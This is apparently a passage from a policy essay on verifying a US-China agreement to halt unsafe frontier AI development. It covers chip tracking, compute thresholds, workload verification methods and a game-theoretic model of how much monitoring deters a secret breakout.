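| CFCs | A small number of companies dominate production | AI promises far more money and power, and has no equivalent substitute |
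| Heritable gene editing | Experts can condemn and isolate a colleague who breaks the norm | One violation could kill everyone |

Daley places AI between missile silos and biotechnology. He draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which examines how a technology's civilian and military uses affect arms control. A silo is easy to recognise and has little to do with civilian life, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large data centre is easy to find, but the same building may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and secret military projects. An inspector who could see everything inside would learn much more than whether the owner was obeying a limit on training.

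AI is also harder to restrict than CFCs were because more money is at stake. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, notes that the CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, while the chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. A company's market value is not comparable to annual sales, but Scher also roughly estimates that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry was.

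Scher also sees a reason for hope in Katzke and Futerman's point that a superintelligence could destroy the state that builds it. Soviet leaders had no such reason to fear Biopreparat, so persuasion could do more for an AI agreement than it did for the biological weapons ban.

Strong beliefs can also make governments more willing to accept inspectors. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that fear of nuclear war led states to accept IAEA inspections they might otherwise have rejected as costly or an insult to their sovereignty. The IAEA also helps members with peaceful nuclear technology, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications. But Finke expects reputation to be the main thing holding great powers to an AI agreement if they cannot shut down one another's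 chips, and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk to its reputation for almost 20 years.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere draw on past cooperation to argue that the two countries need to turn their aims for AI into concrete, checkable claims. The successful treaties above had such claims, including the number of missiles at a base or the tonnes of a chemical in a warehouse. "Neither side will build an unsafe superintelligence" is not yet concrete enough to check. Shih and colleagues describe ways to check narrower claims through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, but warn that some are much less mature than others.

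A government that restricts only what it can check may leave the most dangerous work unrestricted. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a nuclear test ban, while the Soviet Union offered three. They could not agree, so the treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions, but permitted them underground. Both countries then carried out more tests than they had before the treaty. A limit on large training runs could have a similar result if laboratories kept making AI more capable through better algorithms, or by giving existing models more computing time to reason.

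## What can be monitored: chips, data centres and research

Negotiators trying to halt unsafe AGI would have to start with what they can detect, as negotiators did in 1963, and that is mainly compute. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can measure compute, and only a few companies have much of it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of factories make, whereas anyone can copy an idea or a trained model for almost nothing.

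### The draft agreement's limits

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that relies on monitoring AI chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring. The draft measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", after one of Nvidia's AI chips. Any cluster larger than 16 of these would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. A 2026 conference version kept the same thresholds.

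| Training compute | Rule above this level | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of models that already exist (post-training) | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training | 2 years |

The times assume that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and spend half their capacity on useful work. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The other times are 10 and 100 times longer. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the maximum legal size could therefore cross the monitoring threshold in about a week, but would need about two years of continuous computing to reach the banned level.

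Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The rule would affect few hobbyists. Chips count as a single cluster if they are in the same place or have a fast enough connection, so an owner could not avoid the rule by spreading three eight-chip servers around one building.

The ban would rule out training runs as large as some that developers have already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much compute is used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they set the compute limit low to leave a margin for error. Companies could keep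 running their existing models.

These limits work only if inspectors know about the large clusters. The next table combines the draft's judgements about how hard clusters are to find with the same training-time calculation.

| Undeclared H100s | How hard they are to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Probably difficult | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
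| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in less than two weeks, and intelligence agencies might not find it. That would not necessarily be a catastrophe, since many models beyond the limit already exist and the same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Still, satellites and electricity records are not enough to reliably detect such a cluster, so monitors have to track the chips themselves.

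### From the factory to the data centre

Chip factories are the easiest place to start monitoring. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory they need. A secret copy of this supply chain would be very hard to build. But China has its own emerging chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

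Under the draft, monitors follow each chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly to installation in a declared facility. A factory they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and need approval for the transfer. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, since otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap and keep using them. At any time, the number of chips produced minus the number destroyed should equal the number inspectors can find.

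Nobody has kept such a record for the chips already sold. The draft would give each country 120 days to locate its clusters, move them to declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. Each country would update the register every 90 days. Large data centres could usually stay where they are, under the same owners.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They therefore disagree with people who think existing chips can be ignored because new production will soon dwarf them. If a country has a million H100-equivalents and its register is 99% complete, 10,000 chips are unregistered, which is enough to exceed the training ban's limit in little more than a day.

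A government can find smaller clusters by requiring owners to report them, checking sales records and interviewing the technicians who build data centres. These methods work well against a company that hides chips from its government, but badly when the government itself is hiding them, because it controls the police who carry out the search. The draft therefore lets foreign inspectors observe the process, and the United States and China would each keep using their own spies and satellites.

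It also provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council that approves them initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. As written, either country could veto an inspection of its own territory, which would arouse suspicion but leave the other unable to see what was inside the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has yet requested one.

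Location checks could help keep the register accurate. They usually work by timing a chip's reply to a signal from a server in a known place. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves the chip is nearby. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's tracking tool covers 100,000 chips and that Nvidia plans to require location checks from foreign companies that rent out its chips, though it has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They could therefore show that someone had smuggled a chip to another country, but not that they had moved it to a secret building across town.

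### What the chips are doing

The draft permits inference (running a finished model) on existing models such as chatbots, so inspectors at a monitored data centre have to tell it apart from training a forbidden successor. If they cannot, the chips must be switched off, which inspectors can confirm in person.

One way to allow inference but not training is to restrict the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needed much more communication between chips than inference did, so slow cables could make large-scale training impractical. This would fail if researchers learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft also bans research on decentralised training.

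Inspectors could also measure the electricity that chips use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) placed a sensor outside a GPU and recorded its current for 23.4 hours while it was idle, running models or training them. A detection program was trained only on permitted work and designed to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

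The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre, inspectors would face more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only patterns across many chips, though nobody has shown how well that would work at this scale. Kimpson also found that if the monitor's reference recording was corrupt, it could miss training and give no sign of a fault, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording.

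A more precise approach is to repeat some of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describe a design with four main steps:

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record the data that passes between chips.
2. The owner keeps the recordings and gives the inspectors only a signed hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
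3. The inspectors later choose some recordings at random, and the owner has to load them into a secure computer with no outside connection.
4. This computer checks the recordings against the hashes, repeats the declared work and reports whether the results match.

The owner commits to the records before learning which ones the inspectors will choose, so the owner cannot write a convincing false version afterwards. Random sampling also limits how many records the inspectors need to check. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the data centre has a million records or a billion. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks.

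Sampling cannot catch work that never entered the records, so the design also needs evidence that the chips did no unrecorded work, such as answers to surprise queries about the contents of their memory. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, may eventually replace the repeated work, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

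*AI 2040*, the plan from the AI Futures Project, recommends starting with systems that verify only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, thinks these systems could support a worldwide pause on training, but warns against relying on them alone. Verifying that a training run stayed within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. The draft agreement needs this training verification because it permits monitored training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Until the technology to verify training exists, American and Chinese inspectors would review the code and data at the site and approve each run in writing.

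### How soon the tools could be ready

With existing technology, governments could send inspectors, count chips, install cameras and confirm that a data centre is switched off. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Methods for checking what a working data centre is doing are much less mature. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, though better tools would let them be switched on again.

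Two governments that were frightened enough could verify a shutdown now, but it would be enormously disruptive for everyone who uses AI. Waiting for better verification tools would make an agreement less disruptive, so governments would need less conviction to accept it, but AI development would continue in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues expect controls built into chips to take two to five years to develop if they have to resist a capable state that fears getting caught. They think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in another one to two years, if monitors had already located them. Governments would therefore have secure remote monitoring three to seven years after serious work began. Weaker versions might be available within months.

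Work on verifying AI treaties is under way but small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an early workshop on the subject that drew about 40 people. A broader meeting in May 2026, the *AViD Workshop 2026*, drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system for repeating declared work, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. *Fides*, an open-source project that tests part of the same approach, reports that Amodo listed 17 strands of engineering work the approach needs and counted only four as active. Progress so far may have been slow more because few people are working on the problem than because it is hard.

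Since no single tool is dependable yet, states could combine several that fail for different reasons. One proposal has six layers: controls on chips, network taps, external sensors, interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence. A cheat who fooled the sensors would still have to stop the staff from talking. The layers help less if one failure defeats several at once. For example, an undeclared data centre has no taps, sensors or auditors.

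In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that whether states can agree at all may depend on what they can verify. They make pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification will be, and argue that spending money on it now gives states more agreements to choose from later.

### Auditing companies' own accounts

Companies could begin a proposal from the AI Futures Project much sooner. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between developing better AI, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors would check that the reports are accurate and that the company has no unreported compute. Lifland argues that nearly every other limit depends on this, because a company could use unmonitored chips to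 do whatever the rules forbid. Enforcing even a delay on a company's internal use of new models requires knowing what all its chips are running.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how the accounts would work. The company logs every job, including who ran it, when, and on which chips, and converts the totals into a common unit. Software and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. Work that improves both capability and safety counts as capability research, which makes it harder to disguise capability research as safety research. The company might publish its figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as harmless.

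In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company with no limits spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. In another, a company that is deliberately slowing down spends 20% on capability research and 51% on serving customers. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify such a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to find loopholes. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even against a company trying hard to evade them. This is a forecast, since nobody has tried the audits under those conditions.

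An audit accurate to within 6% could verify a large slowdown but not a halt, assuming the 6% is a share of a company's total compute. A company that reports using 20% for capability research might really be using 26%, which is still far below 64%. But if the company has a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to reach the draft agreement's banned level of training compute in under five hours.

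Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal liability so that an American court could punish a company for lying in its accounts. But China would have little reason to rely on an auditor who answered to the American government, so audited disclosure is most useful at first as a way for a country to restrain its own companies. Foreign inspectors could later test the logs with taps and repeated calculations.

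### Ideas, small experiments and better algorithms

Even if inspectors could account for every large cluster, better algorithms could keep making AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Lifland adds that if a pause delays only training runs, software improvements will accumulate, and AI could advance suddenly when training resumes.

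The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. It permits work on narrower AI, such as systems for drug discovery or self-driving cars. The boundary would be hard to draw because a more efficient training method for a medical model may also work for a general one.

Small experiments are the main difficulty in monitoring research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an estimate that developers created about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models using fewer than eight H100-equivalents each, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100-equivalents is half the size of the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the compute at which monitoring begins. Nobody has a reliable way to find all such clusters. However,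 ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers who want to know whether an idea is useful usually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research. Eight target secret projects, 12 apply to declared organisations such as AI companies, five check what monitored chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous knowledge or models from spreading. Some are ordinary, such as asking several employees to sign statements that no forbidden research is taking place. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding secret projects, and automated checks to be best for declared organisations.

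Whistleblowing requires little new technology. Governments could offer anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposure is much more likely when more people know the secret. If each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 staff has an 87% chance of being exposed that year, compared with 18% for a project with 20 staff.

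Such figures should be treated with caution, because the Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff and still stayed hidden for years. People who fear prison, or who believe their country needs the weapon, may be much less willing to talk. AI also reduces the number of people who have to know about a secret project. In June 2026, Scher expected AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. A secret project might then need a data centre and only a few trusted engineers.

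Interviewing researchers is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. About 50 inspectors, each doing one interview per working day, could interview 10,000 researchers once a year. The draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher may not reveal a secret state project in front of an official. Interviews are more likely to reveal that a well-known scientist has vanished or cannot explain the past year's work.

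Better lie detection would help only if it were extremely accurate. Suppose ten of the 10,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and a test catches 90% of liars while wrongly flagging 10% of honest people. The test would flag nine offenders and 999 innocent researchers. Scher suggests that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but it would be a poor basis for accusing another country of cheating.

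Code review is better suited to declared organisations. Inspectors could have an AI screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations. They would need to be sure that the AI saw everything and that nobody had tricked it. In the draft, training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so reviewers would also look for undeclared methods. This could catch a secret group that discovered a better algorithm on a few chips and then tried to use it on a large monitored cluster, but not a group with its own large secret cluster.

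Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Someone could use one to test new algorithms or run AI systems that do research, and neither necessarily requires a large training run. The draft is weakest here because Scher and colleagues wrote it when existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warned that once models could, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. Governments would therefore have to inspect more of the world's ordinary AI use the longer they waited.

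Making the research illegal might still reduce it greatly, because most scientists and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. It is also of little use for predicting what would happen if a government secretly ordered its own scientists to continue.

### What inspectors would learn

Monitoring methods differ a good deal in how much they would reveal beyond whether the owner is following the rules.

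| Method | What the inspecting side learns | State of the method in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection and chip counts | Where the chips are, how many there are, and whatever visitors see | Usable now |
| Location checks | A chip's rough position | Nvidia has a tool but no start date for requiring it |
| Power sensors | When chips are busy, and the general type of work | Small experiments |
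| Network taps and repeated work | Hashes, then whether sampled records match | Pilot systems in development |
| Controls built into chips | Whether a chip is following the rules | Two to five years of development |
| Audited disclosure | Shares of compute for the public, detailed logs for the auditor | Basic version possible soon |
| AI-assisted code review | Possible violations | Ordinary tools exist, but not a version that rivals could trust |
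| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever the person knows and chooses to tell | Usable now |

Amodo argues that the two sides should agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep everything else hidden, including trained models and customers' data. With taps and repeated calculations, inspectors could learn that a data centre ran only an approved model without seeing what anyone asked it. The owner would have to trust that the secure computer leaked nothing, and the inspectors would have to trust that its reports were accurate, so both would need to examine it or compare it with machines of their own.

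The monitoring methods that are ready now protect confidential information much less well than mature technology would. An inspector walking through a data centre may notice its cooling system or the names of its customers. A whistleblower may reveal military secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Governments that wanted an agreement quickly would have to accept the greater risk of exposure unless they switched the chips off.

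Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites, such as military or intelligence data centres, rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign visitors. This might persuade a military to accept monitoring. But rivals would worry most about these sites, and other countries might think it unfair if the great powers' facilities were treated more leniently.

Cryptography also cannot hide where the chips are. The draft gathers them into a limited number of known facilities, partly so that other countries could disable them more easily if the owner broke the agreement. A government that depends on those chips for its economy or defence would be giving its rivals a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, and better ways of keeping data confidential do not remove it.

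## How much monitoring deters cheating, and for how long

Even several of these tools together would miss some cheating, and all of them require money or some loss of secrecy, so governments have to decide how much monitoring is enough. Gan answers this with a game using the payoffs from the earlier example. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Early in a pause, modest monitoring makes cheating unprofitable, but the amount needed rises every month.

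### The cheat's gamble

In the game, a leading country proposes a level of monitoring to a follower. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring up front, and each then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret.

Suppose only one of the two countries cheats. Monitors find secret programmes at an average rate of m per month, so a rate of 0.05 means about a 5% chance of discovery in any one month. Discovery helps only if it comes within the response window, w, the number of months before the other country's answer would come too late. The other country can then restart its own programme, and the breakout becomes a race. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, which separated the task of collecting information from those of judging whether a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time.

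The chance that monitors find nothing in w months is e⁻ᵐʷ. A cheat therefore gets the breakout payoff, T, with probability e⁻ᵐʷ, and otherwise gets the racing payoff, R. A country that complies gets the cooperation payoff, C. Both pay for monitoring whether or not they cheat, so its cost does not affect this choice. Cheating does not pay if

e⁻ᵐʷT + (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ)R ≤ C

Subtracting R from both sides gives e⁻ᵐʷ(T − R) ≤ C − R. Taking logarithms then gives the deterrence condition:

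m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R))

Gan defines the breakout temptation, ξ, as the natural log of the gain from a successful breakout divided by the gain from cooperation, with both gains measured relative to racing. The gains are 2.2 and 1.5, so ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a response window of 12 months, monitors need to make 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings a month to deter cheating.

The countries also have to be willing to pay. Monitoring at rate m costs each of them ηm, where η is the unit cost, set at 27 in the example. A country accepts only if C − ηm is at least R, which gives the participation condition:

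m ≤ (C − R)/η

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating, so the most monitoring either will accept is 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. They need only 0.032, so an agreement is possible, though monitoring at that rate uses up 0.86 of each country's gain.

At the low rate of 0.032 per month, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and would have only about a 32% chance of finding it within the 12-month window. That is still enough to deter cheating, because a government gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if monitors find the programme in time. Whistleblowers alone might make detection this likely. If each staff member had a 1% yearly chance of reporting the project, as in the earlier example, a staff of 38 would be enough to deter a government from starting it.

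### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

At this level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. The monitoring deters a government that weighs the gamble as the model assumes, but not one that miscalculates or wants control more than its rival realises. To cut a cheater's chance of success to 5%, monitors need ln(20)/12 = 0.25 findings a month, about 4.5 times the rate the parties would pay for. The table applies Gan's formulas to four rates.

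| Findings a month | Chance of catching a breakout within 12 months | Cost to each country | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032, enough to deter | 32% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.056, the most they would pay for | 49% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.134 | 80% | 3.6 | −2.1 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 6.7 | −5.2 |

In this example, survival and sole control of the future are together worth 5, so a 95% chance of catching a cheat would cost more than a country could hope to win. The unit cost of monitoring would have to fall from 27 to about 6 before the parties would pay for it.

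The difference between deterring and preventing violations matters much more when one breakout could kill everyone than in a treaty on battleships, where an undetected violation brings a modest advantage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a government attempts a breakout despite the odds. With just enough monitoring to deter a rational cheat, the overall chance of a successful breakout is almost 7%, compared with 0.5% under the stricter monitoring.

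Detecting a breakout can make catastrophe more likely if the other country responds by racing. In Gan's example, the probability of catastrophe is 20% if one country advances unopposed and 40% if both race. If the other country races whenever it detects a breakout, an attempt ends in catastrophe about 26% of the time when monitors have a 32% chance of catching it, and 39% of the time when they have a 95% chance. As long as racing is the only response, better detection reduces the danger by discouraging attempts, but makes any attempt that still occurs more dangerous. Preventing catastrophe after a breakout requires some way to stop the cheat's programme.

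### Whether the other country would really restart

The threat to restart development deters cheating only if the potential cheat believes it. Once monitors have found a secret programme, the other country has already paid for the monitoring and must choose between racing and waiting. Restarting gives it a half share of control, worth 2, with a 60% chance of surviving, for an expected gain of 1.2. It also spends an extra 0.6 on development and accepts extra risk to its survival worth 0.2. The gain exceeds the combined 0.8, so the threat is credible.

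This changes if racing looks too dangerous. With Gan's other values unchanged, a country that puts the risk from a race above 53% would rather wait than race, so its rival can break out without fear of a response, however good the monitoring is.

Persuasion can therefore weaken deterrence if it convinces governments that a race is much more dangerous than a single programme. Suppose both governments believe that a race has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe and a single programme only 20%. Each is still tempted to break out, and neither would respond to the other's breakout by racing. If they instead believed that a single programme was as dangerous as a race, neither would want to break out. Arguments that stress only the danger of racing leave out the danger of a single programme, which matters most here.

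In Gan's scenario where a race carries an 80% risk, the threat to race is not credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive. The agreement can therefore sustain itself for only about four months, and something else would have to hold it together before then. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little by cooperating that they almost immediately stop being willing to pay for monitoring.

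Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the more damage retaliation would do, the larger the prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike. The paper's model of an AGI race has no equivalent second strike. Waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe in that model, so even a far worse catastrophe would not make waiting more attractive. Gan's game is less bleak, because a lone programme is less dangerous than two and a cheat who is discovered ends up 2.2 worse off than one who succeeds. But the discovered cheat can still race with an even chance of winning, which is a mild penalty compared with a nuclear strike.

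### If each expects the other to cheat

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is good enough to deter cheating. A country that pauses while its rival cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if monitors detect the cheating in time and 0.6 if they don't. It gets 1.0 for certain if it cheats too. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will therefore cheat.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different game, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When both states fear losing control, but not enough to pause regardless of what the other does, the game is a stag hunt. In this "Trust" world, as the paper calls it, the outcome depends on diplomacy and on how each state interprets the other's intentions.

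With more monitoring, countries need less trust in each other to comply. At 0.032 findings a month, a country that is certain its rival will comply does equally well by complying or cheating, so any doubt leads it to cheat. By the same formulas, it needs to be 64% confident in its rival at 0.04 findings a month, and only 36% confident at 0.056. But at 0.056, monitoring uses up the whole gain from cooperating. Governments that trust each other more need less monitoring and can keep more of that gain, so persuasion still helps in an agreement that relies on inspectors.

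### Why the window shrinks

The example begins with a follower that is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up would take that long because 81% of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. Both figures are based on judgements by Lifland and colleagues, who put the American lead over China at four to eight months and thought China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

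During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, the follower's research capacity doubles only once a year. A secret programme that starts later needs to make the same progress but has more compute, so the leader has less time to respond.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed a month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
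|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need. Since they will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, the window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, and it falls below that at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay for enough of it. The leader's lead looks the same throughout, so a government that watched only the capability gap would not notice that its time to respond was running out.

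A fixed standard for inspectors fails for the same reason. A promise to detect any breakout within 10 months is good enough on the first day, when the follower needs 12 months to overtake the leader. A year later the follower needs only 8.6 months, so it could overtake the leader before inspectors detect the breakout.

The date moves a good deal with the terms of the agreement:

| Change to the example | Last month the agreement is supportable |
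|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

Gan assumes that without an agreement on safety research, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the treaty commits the follower to match the leader, and inspectors check that it does, the risk of catastrophe while both comply falls from 10% to 6.8%. This makes cooperation worth more without changing the value of a breakout, so the parties can tolerate a shorter window.

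The pause in the example lasts 36 months. With monitoring at half the cost, the game stops applying at month 31.8 because the follower no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. A shorter pause might therefore avoid the problem. In a 24-month pause, the follower would run out of time by about month 17, before the window became too short, although a late cheat would still enter the next race in a better position. Renewing the pause would not restore the conditions at its start, however, because the chips installed in the meantime would still be there. Finke argues that a fixed expiry date also lets developers who are confident that governments will not renew an agreement spend its final months preparing to speed up, so the limits may have to become stricter as the date approaches.

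Gan designed the test partly for the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan's full pause lasts five years, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's example.

### When the rivals are equally strong

An article in Lawfare argued that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, but Gan's results suggest that it is also harder to keep. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader does not depend on copying, and would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the parties would pay for, so no agreement can start. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formulas it would last only about five months.

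If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. Unless a small lead is useless, the other country then has no time to respond, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. If a breakout becomes decisive only after the cheating country has made as much progress as it would in the first 12 months of an all-out race, the agreement is supportable until month 12.4. If six months of progress is enough, the agreement is never supportable. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that racing is most likely to be the only stable outcome when the two states are nearly level, because each sees a good chance of winning by cutting corners.

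A clear leader creates a different problem if its lead would also help it win a race, because the side with the smaller stake is more tempted to cheat. If the leader's share of control is 55% instead of 50%, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8, and at 60% it falls to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues call one version of this "Subversion", in which the front-runner pauses because it fears catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

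### Invented values and unknown rates

Changing Gan's illustrative values can rule out an agreement. If one country values control at 8 instead of 4, deterring it takes 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than the 0.056 its rival is willing to support, so they cannot agree even on the first day. Neither government can see what the other values, and a country that wants control more than it admits would accept the weaker monitoring and then cheat.

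The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain, and the example may greatly overstate it. In Gan's game, enough monitoring to deter cheating uses up more than half of the gain from cooperating. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial verification hardware would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and might add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. If monitoring required only money, an agreement could last much longer than 18.9 months, and preventing breakouts might be affordable too. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the military secrets that inspection might expose. Coe and Vaynman consider that exposure the main reason arms control is rare.

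Nobody knows what share of cheating real monitors would detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far are traceable to the companies that own them, and that about a million (5% of the total) might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Hiding even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but inspectors could not completely rule it out.

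A secret programme might not need that many. In Gan's model, the follower does its own research at a pace that 1.7% of the leader's compute could support, and copying supplies the rest of its progress. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The post puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20%. These are judgements, and *additional research for plan a* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

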